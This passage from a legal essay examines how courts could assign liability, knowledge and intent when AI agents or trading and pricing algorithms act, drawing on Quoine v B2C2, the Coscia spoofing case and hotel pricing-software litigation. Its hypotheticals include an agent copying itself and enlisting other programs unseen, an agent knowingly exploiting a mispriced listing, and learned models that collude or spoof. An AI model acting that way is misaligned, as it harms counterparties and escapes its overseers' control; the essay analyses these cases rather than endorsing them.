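A court still has to identify the careless person, and *Operational Agency* suggests looking for evidence in how the system works. How strongly the system pursues a goal would stand in for intent, its ability to predict for foresight, and its safety features for the standard of care. A causal diagram would then connect these features with the choices of the developer, the deployer, the user and anyone who adapted the model. In the paper's main example, a user asks a program for a report on market trends, and the program launches several others, which copy a great deal of copyrighted material. The user asked for nothing unlawful and nobody can sue the programs, so a court would look for whoever gave them so much freedom with no safeguard against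 copying.

This would give the bookseller a human decision to point to, since somebody presumably chose to let the AI agent turn off heating without confirmation. The developer's intent would be harder to show, because a system can pursue its goal by methods that its developer tried hard to prevent, so how it pursued the goal is poor evidence of what she wanted. The analysis would probably also be expensive, and a £40,000 claim may not justify the cost.

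*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) argues that holding humans liable will not be enough. People can't supervise AI agents perfectly, and an agent may do something harmful without telling anyone. It may also be unclear which agent did it. The paper opens with a householder in 2030 who accepts an offer to speed up his internet connection. An AI agent then makes seventeen copies of itself, which enlist other companies' programs. Three months later the FBI visits, because his network has been using a defence contractor's network. Some of the programs involved no longer exist, and none of the companies acknowledges the program that approved the connection.

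Arbel and colleagues propose an "A-corp", a company that humans own and AI systems run. It could hold property, make contracts and be sued. An action would count as the A-corp's only if it carried the company's digital certificate, so investigators could trace it to the owners. The paper calls this link to a human "thin" identity. "Thick" identity means sorting AI agents into lasting units with coherent goals, so that a penalty falls on the right one. Arbel and colleagues expect A-corps to develop thick identity by themselves. Nearly every goal requires money and computing power, so the AI systems in charge would have reason to share control only with others that have the same goals, and to avoid harm that would cost the A-corp damages.

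An A-corp would remove the basic obstacle to vicarious liability, because a legal person can owe duties and commit wrongs. But an A-corp with its own assets and many customers resembles the doctor in the Barclays case, so the firm that hired it would probably not be vicariously liable for it. Its owners could be responsible only where they could reasonably have averted the harm. If the A-corp ran out of money, the victim might get nothing. *Operational Agency* describes a comparable arrangement in Roman law. A master could give a slave a fund to trade with, and creditors could claim only up to the fund's value unless the master had ordered the deal. Any legislature that created A-corps would have to require insurance or a substantial reserve.

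Shruti Rajagopalan raises a different objection to legal personality in an abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026). She argues that for two thousand years, companies, Hindu idols and other nonhuman legal persons have acted through human officeholders whom the law could find, question, prosecute and replace. An A-corp would have human owners, but nobody a court could ask why it had made a decision. *The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) concludes that courts can achieve the practical aims of personhood by attributing an AI system's conduct to existing persons, and for some purposes would treat that conduct as intentional. Applying this to a company requires an account of how it can intend something that none of its employees intended.

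### How a company's systems can show its state of mind

American criminal law usually attributes to a company the state of mind of an individual officer, employee or agent who acted within the scope of his authority and at least partly for the company's benefit. *The (Guilty) Brain of the Firm* traces this rule to a 1909 Supreme Court decision. If a program did the work and no human knew what it was doing, there may be no state of mind to attribute to the company.

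Bant's alternative is "systems intentionality", the theory that a company's state of mind lies in its systems, policies and practices, including automated ones. She compares the company to a cook following a cake recipe. Anyone watching can tell that the cook means to bake a cake, even if a machine beats the eggs or the cook's assistant secretly hopes the cake will fail. If the cook claims to be making a cake but keeps producing pancakes and never changes the recipe, the sensible conclusion is that the cook wants pancakes. A broken food processor might be an excuse, but Bant would require the cook to prove it.

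The High Court of Australia had a chance to apply this theory in *Productivity Partners v ACCC* (2024), in which the consumer regulator sued a vocational college. Under a government loan scheme, the state paid students' fees to the college, and the students owed the state the fee plus 20%. The college paid recruiters commission for enrolments, and many of them used misleading claims, pressure or "free" laptops. According to *The game is up for corporate fraudsters* (Bant, 2024), the college originally checked whether students understood the debt and were capable of the course. About half withdrew before the college became entitled to the money.

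In September 2015 the college removed two of these controls. Its income from the scheme rose from A$326,125 in August to about A$18.9 million in December. The court held that this system was unconscionable and so breached Australian consumer law. It also held that the college's acting chief executive, Mr Wills, was knowingly involved, according to the High Court of Australia's official summary of *Wills v Australian Competition and Consumer Commission* (2024).

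The college said it had never intended the recruiters to behave badly. Justices Gordon and Edelman, in separate opinions, relied on its system to find that it had acted knowingly and intentionally. Gordon wrote that corporations "'think' and act through systems". The reasoning is persuasive on these facts. The college had the controls because it knew that recruiters might enroll unsuitable people, so it knew the risk when it removed them.

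Bant calls the decision a "game-changer", which may be premature. Only two of the seven judges clearly adopted this reasoning, although she thinks two others arguably endorsed Gordon's. A human being, Wills, also knew the essential facts, so the case did not test what happens when nobody does. Edelman referred to systems built with the authority of senior people. Bant fears that this condition would let a company deny responsibility for long-standing malpractice by arguing that its senior officers had not noticed it.

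Bant applies the theory to software by treating a program's default settings and limits as evidence of what the company wanted. That makes sense for a deterministic program, because somebody chose the settings, but it is less convincing for a learned model. She presumes that a company knows the critical features of its systems, since otherwise they would work only by luck. But a company can rely on a learned model for years without knowing what it will do next.

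However, the company knows what it has built around the model. In the Law Commission's example, the first false letter to an investor might be a genuine mistake. But if investors complain and the company keeps the system running because it brings in money, or if the company removes a fact-checking step to send letters faster, it is in much the same position as the college. A court that accepted Bant's theory could find that the company knew it was misleading people, even if no employee had read the letters.

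## What a party knew when two programs made a contract

A court may also have to decide what a company knew about the person it was dealing with. Suppose a wholesaler means to offer laptops at $900 each but types $9. A buyer who notices the slip and accepts cannot hold the wholesaler to that price. Lawyers call the wholesaler's error a unilateral mistake because only one side is mistaken. If the buyer believes the price is real, the contract normally stands, since otherwise anyone who regretted a deal could escape it by claiming to have misunderstood it.

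The Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020) sets out two versions of the rule:

- At common law, the rules that judges have built up case by case, the other side must actually have known of a mistake about a fundamental term, such as the price. Shutting one's eyes to the obvious counts as knowing. The contract is then void, meaning that it never existed.
- In equity, a more flexible body of rules that English judges developed alongside the common law, constructive knowledge is enough, but the other side must also have behaved unconscionably. The contract is then voidable. It stands until a court sets it aside, and the court may refuse if an innocent third party has since bought the goods.

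English courts seem to doubt that the equitable version exists, but Singapore's accept it.

At common law, the mistake has to be about what the parties are agreeing to, not about a reason for agreeing. In *Smith v Hughes* (1871), a racehorse trainer bought oats that he thought were old, and the farmer supplied new ones. If the trainer had merely assumed that the oats were old, he had to take them, even if the farmer knew of his assumption. He could refuse them only if he believed the farmer was promising old oats and the farmer knew he believed this.

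These rules assume that a person is paying attention when the parties agree. The electronic-agent statutes let two programs make a contract without any person being aware of it at the time, but a court must then decide whose knowledge counts.

### A password change and a price of ten bitcoins

Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange in Singapore. B2C2, an English company, traded on it as a market maker, continuously offering to buy and sell and earning the difference between its two prices. Quoine was also a market maker on its own exchange and did about 98% of the market making there. In April 2017, one unit of the cryptocurrency ether was worth about 0.04 bitcoin.

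The Singapore International Commercial Court's *B2C2 Ltd v Quoine Pte Ltd* (2019), the trial judgment, describes how the price went wrong:

1. On 13 April, Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to update its own market-making program. The program could no longer read prices from other exchanges and stopped placing new orders for ether. Quoine did not notice, because the alert that should have warned it was switched off.
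2. Over the next six days, the existing orders gradually ran out. Late on 19 April so few remained that the exchange's software calculated that two customers, Pulsar and Yu Tomita, no longer had enough security for the ether they had borrowed from Quoine.
3. The software automatically began buying ether for them, at the best price available, to repay the loans. For Pulsar, it used up the offers at around 0.04 bitcoin and then took others at between 0.05 and 1 bitcoin.
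4. At 11.52 p.m., B2C2's program offered ether at 9.99999 and 10 bitcoins. Nobody was offering it for less, so the exchange's software accepted.

The Court of Appeal counted 13 such trades, although the trial judge had counted seven. Together, the trades gave B2C2 3,092.517116 bitcoins for 309.2518 ether. That ether would normally have fetched about 12.4 bitcoins, so B2C2 gained roughly 3,080 bitcoins.

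According to an earlier ruling in the case, the Singapore International Commercial Court's *B2C2 Ltd v Quoine Pte Ltd* (2017), B2C2 made an ordinary sale of 46.8384 ether at 11.29 p.m. the same evening. It received 0.03969496 bitcoin for each, or about 1.86 bitcoins in all. Less than half an hour later, because of the error, the same quantity would have brought in 468.384 bitcoins. Pulsar's account held only about 13.5 bitcoins, but the exchange's software took more than 3,000 from it because nobody had programmed the software to check the balance first.

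Maxime Boonen, a founder of B2C2, had written nearly all of its program. The program normally calculated a price from the 20 best orders on the exchange. To stop it from failing when there were too few orders, Boonen gave it fixed fallback prices, which he called "deep prices". The fallback price for selling ether was close to infinity at first, then about 50 bitcoins. In June 2016 he lowered it to 10 bitcoins, partly so that the exchange would not reject the order. He told the court that he wanted a price B2C2 "would not regret", and that he had thought a sale at that price was possible but unlikely. Quoine's expert saw signs in the program's design that Boonen meant to exploit other people's errors, but the trial judge believed Boonen.

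At 6.15 the next morning, Boonen emailed Quoine about a "Major Quoine database breakdown" and asked it to call urgently. Quoine cancelled the trades and took back the bitcoins. Under Quoine's terms, a filled order was "irreversible", so B2C2 sued for breach of contract. Quoine replied that the trades were not binding, because its customers had been mistaken about the price and B2C2 knew or should have known about the mistake. Quoine was not a party to those trades, but the appeal judges assumed it could rely on its customers' mistake.

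### Why the programmer's mind counted

On 24 February 2020, the Court of Appeal decided the contract claim for B2C2 by four judges to one. Chief Justice Sundaresh Menon, writing for the majority, held that the customers had not made the kind of mistake that would defeat the claim. They had assumed that the exchange would work properly, much as the racehorse trainer may have assumed that the oats were old. Both programs had handled the price itself exactly as their programmers had instructed.

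That was enough to defeat Quoine at common law. But the court left open whether equity might help someone who made this kind of mistaken assumption, so Menon then considered what B2C2 knew.

The judge reasoned that nobody on either side was aware of the trades when they happened, so asking what the parties knew at that moment would not help. But B2C2's program was deterministic and could only do what Boonen had set it to do, so a court could work backwards from the offer to the person who had decided that the program would make it. The question was whether Boonen knew, or should have known, that such an offer would "only ever be accepted" by someone who had made a mistake, and whether he had set out to exploit that mistake. Boonen did not have to foresee exactly what would go wrong.

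The trial judge, Simon Thorley, had also looked to the programmer's knowledge, but only at the time he wrote the relevant part of the program. Menon extended the period up to the moment when the programs made the contract, and included the knowledge of whoever was running the program, a change noted by the law firm WongPartnership. Suppose Boonen had noticed on 17 April 2017 that orders were drying up, guessed that Quoine's software had failed and left his own program running in the hope of a windfall. As Thorley stated the rule, it would have protected B2C2, because Boonen's state of mind was innocent when he wrote the program in June 2016. Under Menon's version, what Boonen learned in April 2017 would count against B2C2. Menon's version is clearly better, because leaving a program on can be as deliberate as writing it. The change did not affect the outcome for B2C2, since there was no evidence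 that Boonen had noticed anything before the trades.

The words "only ever" make the test very hard to satisfy. A programmer who can imagine one sane buyer, perhaps someone desperate for ether during a real market crisis, does not have the required knowledge. Menon also seems to have applied a stricter test to Quoine than the one he stated. He said that a programmer need not foresee the details, but concluded that Boonen would have had to foresee a "perfect storm" that began with Quoine's failed update and ended with the sales. It would have been more convincing to say that the fallback price had a legitimate use.

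Kelvin Low and Eliza Mik, two legal academics, think that the majority paid too much attention to the program's predictability. Fu, a law student, summarises their objection in *Algorithmic Contracts*, a commentary on the case. Whether a price is absurd depends on the market at the time, which is unpredictable even if the program is predictable. Boonen could know in 2016 that his program might one day quote a price of ten bitcoins, but not how that price would compare with the market on the day.

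The result is easier to defend than the test. Quoine caused the failure, wrote the terms and could have included a clear right to cancel. Dhanoa (2021), in *Making Mistakes with Machines*, agrees with the result but thinks the courts were wrong to consider only what the programmer knew and intended. He would first ask, borrowing from American contract law, whether the party who wants to escape the contract had accepted the risk of what happened. Quoine fairly clearly had. It is less clear that Pulsar had, because it agreed that the exchange could buy ether for it without warning, but hardly that the exchange could spend 3,000 bitcoins Pulsar did not have.

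### Lord Mance's dissent

Jonathan Mance, a former judge of the UK Supreme Court, would have let Quoine cancel the trades. He agreed that the common-law rule did not apply, because the customers had not been mistaken about a term. He also saw a practical reason not to extend the rule. If the trades were void, people who had innocently bought the bitcoins from B2C2 might have to return them. B2C2's program had resold almost a third of them before Quoine stepped in. He relied on equity instead because it could protect such buyers.

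His main objection was that the majority left out the most important evidence, the state of the market on 19 April. When people make a contract, a court judges what they knew in the light of the market at the time. If a seller says "per pound" when he means "per piece", a buyer who knows the going rate will spot the mistake. On the majority's approach, Quoine would have to prove either that Boonen had foreseen these particular trades, which is impossible, or that he believed every conceivable sale at his fallback price would be an error.

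Mance would instead ask what a reasonable trader who knew the circumstances would have thought. If the only possible explanation was a fundamental error, the court could set the contract aside. "Computers are outworkers, not overlords," he wrote, and people who use them do not agree to be bound by whatever an obvious breakdown produces. He did not find this hypothetical question strange, because courts already interpret contracts by what reasonable people would have understood.

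Mance asked what anyone would have recognised, and he thought Boonen's email made the answer obvious. Boonen testified that when he first saw the trades, he wondered whether something incredible had happened in the market. Mance thought this idea could not have lasted more than a second, since B2C2 was connected to 15 exchanges and could see that nothing had. Menon asked what Boonen had planned, and he read the same email as evidence of innocence, because a man who had designed his program to exploit a breakdown would hardly have reported it in alarm. Both readings are plausible because the judges were asking different questions.

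Mance accepted that Quoine had been careless but did not think this decisive, because people who make mistakes are usually at fault to some extent, and the same thing could have happened if a mouse had eaten a cable. He also thought it unconscionable for B2C2 to keep a windfall that it recognised as an error as soon as it saw the trades. He compared the dispute to an English case in which the buyer of a car kept a valuable number plate that the seller had left on it by mistake, and was liable for its value.

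Menon's best answer is that the traders had chosen a system in which nobody would review a trade before it took effect, and had not bargained for a chance to look again. Mance replied that the parties could have used their contract to provide for most mistakes, and that the law of mistake exists partly because parties often do not. His reply is persuasive when the price is 250 times the market rate, but less so at twice the market rate, when a seller might not know for months whether he could keep his money. The scope of Mance's rule is also uncertain. Fountain Court, the chambers of a barrister who acted for B2C2, describes it as requiring that the parties actually recognised the error once they saw the transaction. Mance left open whether it would be enough that they should have recognised it.

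### When nobody chose the price

The majority's reasoning depends on somebody having decided what the program would do. Nobody decides this for a learned model, even if the model always quotes the same price for the same data. A court that traced an offer back to its source would find a training procedure, not anyone's opinion about the price of ether.

Suppose B2C2 had trained a model on years of market data to earn as much as possible. In that data, forced buyers sometimes paid absurd prices when few orders were left, so the model learned to set its price at ten bitcoins in those conditions. The model would profit from mistakes more systematically than Boonen's program did. Yet its developer could truthfully say she had never thought about that price, and Quoine would find it even harder to prove what she knew. The UNCITRAL model law has the same difficulty, because it can also make the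 result depend on what the other party knew or should have known, and that party may also have left everything to a program.

If courts kept looking to what the programmer knew, the defence of mistake would almost never succeed against a learned model. The programmer may also have nothing to do with the deal. Fu points out that teams write complex programs over long periods, usually on instructions from bosses or clients, and that many traders buy their software off the shelf. If a developer secretly trained a model to exploit errors and sold it to an unsuspecting trader, it is not obvious why the trader should be treated as knowing what the developer knew.

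The deployer is a better candidate. Thorley thought that for a simple machine such as a kitchen blender, the knowledge that matters is that of the person who puts in the ingredients and starts it. He turned to the programmer because the person who switches on trading software may have no idea why it works as it does. But with a learned model, the deployer often makes the decisions that Boonen made, such as how far a price may stray from the market and when the program should stop. A court could ask whether the deployer knew that the model sometimes made offers that only a mistaken person would accept. If tests had shown this and the deployer set no limit, the court would find that the deployer knew.

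A weakness of this approach is that a deployer who ran no tests would be in a stronger position. The court could hold that a reasonable trader would have tested the model, but in Singapore such constructive knowledge helps the mistaken party only in equity, where that party must also prove unconscionable conduct. It is hard to show that a deployer took unfair advantage of a problem he never discovered, unless he suspected it and chose not to look.

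Under Menon's longer period, the knowledge of anyone who could have stopped the program also counts. An operator who sees a model selling at 250 times the market rate, realises why and lets it continue clearly knows enough. But B2C2's program placed the disputed orders within 101 seconds, shortly before midnight, and the company's founders monitored trades only from 8 a.m. to 6 p.m. The rule would therefore apply more often to people who exploit a slow failure than to those who profit from a fast one. It could even discourage companies from monitoring trades at night, unless courts treated them as knowing what a reasonable observer would have seen.

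A court might instead accept that nobody had the relevant knowledge. Under the existing rules, the contract would stand and the mistaken party would bear the loss. Professional traders might tolerate this if the exchange's terms let it cancel obviously mistaken trades. Fu objects that most users cannot negotiate such a clause, because the exchange writes the terms.

Mance also accepts that nobody knew of the mistake at the time, but under his approach a court can still release the mistaken party. The approach works as well for a learned model as for Boonen's program, because it does not depend on how the price came about. However, the error must be obvious. That is easy to establish for a cryptocurrency with a published price, but if two AI agents negotiate a five-year warehouse lease with forty connected terms, a mistake may look much like a concession.

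An AI agent built on a language model may also keep a written log of its steps. Suppose a company's AI agent finds laptops listed at $9 and orders 200, after noting in its log that the price is probably an error and the order should go in before the shop corrects it. Nobody reads the log until the shop complains. If an employee had written that note, her knowledge would normally count as the company's and the contract would be void. The shop cannot simply rely on that rule here, because a program is not an agent in law. Neither the developer nor the company knew about the laptops, so on a strict reading of the majority's test, the company might keep them. A court would probably look for a way to avoid that result. Mance's approach offers one, because any reasonable buyer would have suspected that the $9 price was an error.

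## Intent when an algorithm trades or sets prices

In *Quoine v B2C2*, B2C2 kept its bargain partly because the court found no one who knew of a mistake. A prosecution usually fails if the required state of mind is missing, so it matters even more whose mind the court examines. Prosecutors have faced this problem when people used programs for spoofing, a way of deceiving other traders on a financial market, and for price fixing, an agreement between competitors about what to charge.

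### How spoofing earns money

Spoofing means placing an order to buy or sell while intending to cancel it before it trades. An exchange publishes an order book, which lists current offers to buy and sell, with their prices. Traders use it to predict price movements, and a spoofer exploits this by adding orders he does not want filled.

Suppose that buyers on a commodity exchange want 500 barrels of oil at $60.00 and sellers are offering 500 barrels at $60.04.

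1. The spoofer places a genuine order to buy 100 barrels at $60.01.
2. He also offers 5,000 barrels at $60.04. The order book now shows 5,500 barrels for sale and only 600 wanted.
3. Other traders' programs predict that the price will fall. One trader who was holding out for $60.04 sells him 100 barrels at $60.01.
4. He cancels his offer of 5,000 barrels.
5. He then does the same thing in reverse. He offers his 100 barrels at $60.03 and places an order to buy 5,000 at $60.00. Somebody expects the price to rise and buys his 100 barrels, and he cancels the large order.

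The spoofer has made two cents a barrel, or $2 before fees, perhaps in less than a second. An honest market maker might make the same two trades, but she would have to wait for them, and the price might move against her in the meantime. The spoofer's large orders make his small ones trade faster and more reliably, but they also expose him to a serious risk. If someone accepted his offer of 5,000 barrels and the price then rose by ten cents, he would lose $500, which is what he earns from 250 successful rounds. He therefore needs to cancel the large orders very quickly, which a program can do better than he can.

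The anti-spoofing law that Congress passed in 2010 depends on what the trader intended when he placed the order, because cancelling an order is not wrong in itself. Michael Coscia, the defendant in the leading American case, pointed out that high-frequency traders, whose programs trade in fractions of a second, cancel 98% of their orders. Someone who places an order wanting to buy and changes her mind half a second later is innocent, even if the exchange's record of her order looks just like a spoofer's.

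When a program places the order, there may be nobody thinking about it. The prosecution has to show that whoever started the program already meant it to cancel the order.

### The programs that Coscia ordered

*USA v. Michael Coscia*, decided in 2017 by the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Illinois, shows how prosecutors can prove intent when an algorithm trades. Coscia commissioned two programs, Flash Trader and Quote Trader, from the programmer Jeremiah Park and used them for about ten weeks in 2011.

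In one round of copper trading, Coscia's program placed a small order to sell five contracts at 32755 (in the exchange's notation), above the market price. It then placed large orders to buy at 32740, 32745 and 32750, and the small order traded. Next, it placed a small order to buy five contracts at 32750, along with large orders to sell 184 contracts, first at 32770 and then at 32765. This small order also traded, and the program cancelled the large ones. The round took about two-thirds of a second. Coscia repeated this tens of thousands of times, placing more than 450,000 large orders and making $1.4 million.

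Park testified that Coscia had asked for a program that would act "like a decoy" and that the large orders were there to "pump" the market. Park understood this to mean getting a reaction from other traders' algorithms. He had designed the program to cancel the large orders in any of three circumstances:

- a certain time had passed, usually a matter of milliseconds;
- someone had traded against part of a large order;
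- the small order had traded in full.

The trading records matched this design. The charges covered only Coscia's trades on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, but the jury also heard about his trades on the Intercontinental Exchange.

| Exchange | Small orders that traded | Large orders that traded |
|---|---|---|
| Chicago Mercantile Exchange | 35.61% | 0.08% |
| Intercontinental Exchange | about 52% | 0.5% |

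An official of the Intercontinental Exchange said that traders normally place orders of roughly one size and cancel them at one rate. Coscia was the only trader he had examined from that period whose small and large orders had completely different cancellation rates. According to another study in evidence, only 0.57% of Coscia's large orders stayed open for more than a second, compared with 65% of those from other high-frequency traders.

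Coscia argued that his orders were real. Anyone could have traded against them while they were open, and other traders did so thousands of times. He also compared them with lawful orders that cancel themselves, such as a "fill-or-kill" order, which disappears unless someone accepts all of it immediately. Earlier, when investigators asked why his program protected only the large orders from trading, he replied, "That's just how it was programmed." At trial he said that protecting the large orders was common sense because it reduced his risk.

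The jury convicted Coscia on all counts, the judge sentenced him to three years in prison, and he lost his appeal. The Seventh Circuit accepted that his large orders could have traded but held that this did not make the scheme honest, because he had used them to create an illusion about where the market was moving. It distinguished a 2009 case about propane traders, *United States v. Radley*, in which the defendants had been willing to go through with every bid they made. It also rejected the comparison with fill-or-kill orders, because traders design those to trade under certain conditions, whereas Coscia had designed his large orders to avoid trading.

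This reasoning is convincing mainly because of the rule about partial trades. A time limit proves little, since honest traders use them too. But a fill-or-kill order disappears when nobody accepts it in full, whereas Coscia's large orders disappeared when somebody began to accept them. It is very hard to see why he would want that if he hoped to buy or sell the contracts. The trading records showed that the program had worked as Coscia wanted, and Park's evidence ruled out that Park had added the rule on his own initiative.

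The appeal judges had to decide only whether a rational jury could have been sure of Coscia's intent. They said no single piece of evidence necessarily proved spoofing. The case would have been weaker if prosecutors had shown a low rate of completed trades without the program's design, or the design without Park's account of what Coscia had asked for.

### The programmer who did not place the orders

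Jitesh Thakkar's company, Edge Financial Technologies, wrote a trading program for Navinder Sarao, a London trader known for his connection with the "flash crash" of 2010, when American share prices briefly collapsed. Bloomberg Law's *Spoofing Programmer Mistrial Sparks Questions About Future DOJ Prosecutions* reports that Sarao had pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud. In February 2018, prosecutors charged Thakkar with one count of conspiracy to spoof and two counts of spoofing, according to the Justice Department's *United States v. Jitesh Thakkar*.

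The program had what Perkins Coie (2019), a law firm that followed the trial, calls a "back-of-the-book" function for Sarao's large orders. Exchanges often match orders at the same price in the sequence they arrive, so an order that stays at the back of the queue is unlikely to trade. Sarao testified that he had also discussed a function to cancel such orders as soon as they began to trade. Thakkar had drafted the contract for the software, which reflected Sarao's wish not to trade on certain orders. Sarao was confident that Thakkar knew enough about trading to realise what the program was for. But Perkins Coie reports that Sarao conceded he alone made decisions about timing.

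The judge acquitted Thakkar of conspiracy during the trial because there was no evidence of an agreement between him and Sarao. The jury could not agree on the other charges. Perkins Coie's *DOJ Abandons "Secondary" Spoofing Case* (2019) reports that the jurors split ten to two in his favour and that the government decided not to retry him.

Sarao's program seems to have been quite similar to Coscia's, so the design alone cannot explain the different results. Coscia's instructions showed what he wanted to happen to his own orders. Sarao's instructions to Thakkar also showed what Sarao wanted, but Thakkar placed no orders, and the prosecution had to prove that he knew Sarao would use the program to spoof. A programmer may build an odd feature because a customer is paying for it, without asking what it is for. If Sarao had told Thakkar that the large orders were decoys, as Coscia told Park,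 the jury might well have convicted Thakkar. Park, however, was a witness at Coscia's trial, not a defendant.

A hung jury does not create a precedent, and the outcome does not make toolmakers immune. WatersTechnology's *The Jitesh Thakkar Case* carries a warning that such cases will have a chilling effect on financial software developers. The need to prove knowledge already protects most of them, but a developer may still have to go through a trial first. A company that sells a general-purpose trading model would be safer than Thakkar, because it would usually have no customer's instructions to explain away.

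### When people agree and code carries it out

Price fixing requires a different mental element, an agreement, which courts describe as a "meeting of minds". Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American competition statute, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Competitors who agree on prices break the law even if they can show that nobody was worse off. But two hotels do not form an agreement just by watching each other's websites and both settling on $200 a night.

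Intent was straightforward in *United States v. Topkins* (2015). An online poster seller pleaded guilty to agreeing on prices with his competitors. The sellers made the agreement themselves and used computer code to set prices in line with it. The code only saved them from changing each price by hand, so a prosecutor could have brought the same case without it.

Cases are harder when competitors never speak to one another but all buy the same pricing software. Lawyers compare this to a wheel, with the software company as the hub and its contracts with customers as the spokes. To prove a price-fixing conspiracy, claimants must also show a rim, which is an agreement among the customers.

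The Justice Department alleged that landlords had coordinated rents through software from RealPage, which recommended what to charge. The department settled with RealPage, so its case ended without a final ruling on whether using the software amounted to an agreement. Reinhart's *From the Strip to SCOTUS* (2026) reports that similar cases involving RealPage were still pending. American competition authorities have argued that competitors can break the law by using a common algorithm to set their starting prices, even if they end up charging different amounts. According to Arnold & Porter's *Antitrust Implications of Algorithmic Pricing* (2025), the authorities' view is that a software company can invite competitors to act together and that competitors can accept by signing up.

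### Two appeals courts and one hotel program

The Ninth Circuit's *Gibson v. Cendyn Group, LLC*, decided in August 2025, was the first federal appeals court ruling on pricing software. Guests of hotels on the Las Vegas Strip sued the hotels and Cendyn, whose program GuestRev recommends room prices at least daily. A hotel can set GuestRev to "autopilot", which sends the recommended prices straight to the booking system. The guests alleged that Cendyn advertised that customers accepted 90% of its recommendations.

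The guests first claimed that the hotels had agreed among themselves to use the software and follow its prices. The trial judge found too little to suggest such an agreement. During the appeal, the guests dropped that claim and kept only their argument that the hotels' separate contracts with Cendyn had together raised prices.

Judge Bea rejected it. He compared Cendyn to a market research firm that tells several hotels that their guests like to sleep late. The hotels might all start charging for late check-out, but they would still have every reason to compete. Nothing in the contracts stopped a hotel from setting its own prices. Competitors may independently make the same choice, even if each knows what the others are doing.

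The comparison understates what Cendyn does. A hotel that buys a research firm's report must still work out its own price, whereas GuestRev supplies one. But the guests had not alleged that Cendyn used one hotel's confidential data to set another's prices, and Bea said his analysis might change if they had. He also left open whether a company restrains trade when it hands binding pricing decisions to someone else. That question will matter more if companies let AI agents set prices that no employee is allowed to change.

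The American Antitrust Institute, which favours stronger enforcement, objected that the ruling would exempt shared pricing software from scrutiny even though experts agree the software can raise prices (American Antitrust Institute's *AAI Asks En Banc Ninth Circuit to Reconsider Panel's Algorithmic Collusion Opinion*). The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in April 2026.

Three months later, another appeals court revived a claim about Cendyn's software in Atlantic City. The Third Circuit's *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment, Inc* (2026) summarises what the hotel guests there alleged:

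- The hotels continuously sent Cendyn private data on prices and occupancy, and the program used all of it to recommend a price to each hotel.
- Cendyn allowed hotels to override its prices only in "extreme circumstances" and scored them on how often they did so.
- Between 2017 and 2019, the hotels' occupancy fell by 8% while their revenue from rooms rose by about 22%.
- A Cendyn executive had encouraged hotels to avoid a "race to the bottom" when competition became fierce.

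The figures are more suspicious for casinos than they would be for ordinary hotels. A casino makes most of its money from gambling, so an empty room also means lost gambling revenue. Each hotel would normally want to cut its prices to fill its rooms, but would have less reason to if it could rely on the others to keep theirs high. The court held that these allegations, if true, could support an inference that the hotels had agreed. The hotels' power to override the software did not defeat the claim, because people can agree on a price without always sticking to it. The guests also did not have to explain how the program worked before they had a chance to obtain evidence from Cendyn (Paul Weiss, *Third Circuit Revives Algorithmic Pricing Antitrust Claims Against Casino Hotels*, 2026).

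*Third Circuit Reinstates Algorithmic Price Fixing Claims Against Casino Hotels* (Goerlich, Powell and colleagues, 2026) says that the two rulings arguably conflict, which could bring the issue back to the Supreme Court. The conflict is limited, though, because the Las Vegas guests had given up the claim on which the Atlantic City guests succeeded, and only the Atlantic City guests alleged that the software pooled private data. Bea himself wrote that hotels would undoubtedly break the law if they agreed among themselves to follow Cendyn's prices. The Atlantic City ruling only allows the case to continue, so the guests have not yet proved anything.

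The Third Circuit's reasoning about timing is more novel. The hotels had adopted the software at various points over 14 years, which the trial judge took as evidence against a conspiracy. The appeals court replied that AI tools adapt to new data, so collusion might begin long after a hotel first signed up. This is sensible, but it makes the agreement harder to identify. A hotel that bought a forecasting tool in 2004 did not, by buying it, agree to whatever the tool could do in 2018. The guests will presumably need to show that the hotel's managers later understood what the software was doing for all the hotels and chose to keep using it, so the case would still depend on what people knew and did.

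### Programs that learn not to undercut each other

Suppose two petrol stations on the same road each train their own pricing program to maximise profit. They use different software companies and share no private data. Each station buys petrol at $3.00 a gallon and sells 1,000 gallons a day at $3.50, for a daily profit of $500.

If one station cuts its price to $3.40 and sells another 600 gallons, it makes $640 a day. That is worth doing if the other station takes a day to notice. But if the other station's program matches the cut within a minute, each station goes back to selling 1,000 gallons and makes only $400. After enough matched cuts, both programs may leave the price at $3.50. Drivers then pay more than they would if the stations competed, although nobody at either station has agreed to anything or thought about the other's program.

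In simulations that the economist Emilio Calvano and three colleagues published in 2020, learning programs arrived at high prices without communicating. They responded to a price cut with a temporary price war, then gradually returned to the higher price. It is less clear how often this happens in real markets. The Third Circuit was plainly worried about algorithmic collusion, but it also cited a 2019 study by Jeanine Miklós-Thal and Catherine Tucker, who found that better demand predictions can increase a company's temptation to undercut its rivals.

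As the law stands, the petrol stations have probably not broken section 1. Both appeals courts required an agreement, and the Ninth Circuit confirmed that companies may deliberately follow each other's prices without agreeing to. California has restricted common pricing algorithms, and New York has restricted the use of algorithms to set residential rents. Laws aimed at shared software seem unlikely to help drivers when each station has trained its own.

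### Is there a guilty mind to find?

The same problem could arise with spoofing. Suppose that a firm trains a trading model in a simulated market where cancelling orders is free, and rewards it for profit. The model learns that large orders move the price and that it earns the most by cancelling them before anyone accepts. It then does the same on a real exchange. The trader asked only for profit, and the developer never wrote a rule about decoys. The model placed orders that it was always going to cancel, but it is not a person and cannot commit a crime. On this argument, nobody is guilty, even though the conduct is very similar to Coscia's scheme.

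*Operational Agency* says a program's autonomy shields the people involved, because it obscures what they intended and what was foreseeable, and legal rules depend on both. Charging them as helpers may not solve the problem, since a helper generally must have known what was going to happen.

Training a model does not fully protect a firm, however, because some training choices would reveal intent nearly as clearly as Coscia's instructions to Park. If the firm penalised the model whenever a large order traded, it taught the model to avoid the same outcome that Coscia's program avoided. A court could also consider what the trader learned once the model was running. Suppose his daily report shows that 36% of the small orders traded and almost none of the large ones did, and he increases the model's budget. Even if he did not intend to spoof at first, a jury could infer that he later did.

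Some legal rules treat near-certainty that a result will follow as intent. Applied to spoofing, that standard would cover honest high-frequency traders, who are nearly certain that most of their orders will be cancelled but would be glad to have them filled. The prosecution should therefore have to show that the trader recognised the large orders as bait and wanted the model to go on using them.

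If the trader never looked at the report, there are at least three ways to hold someone responsible.

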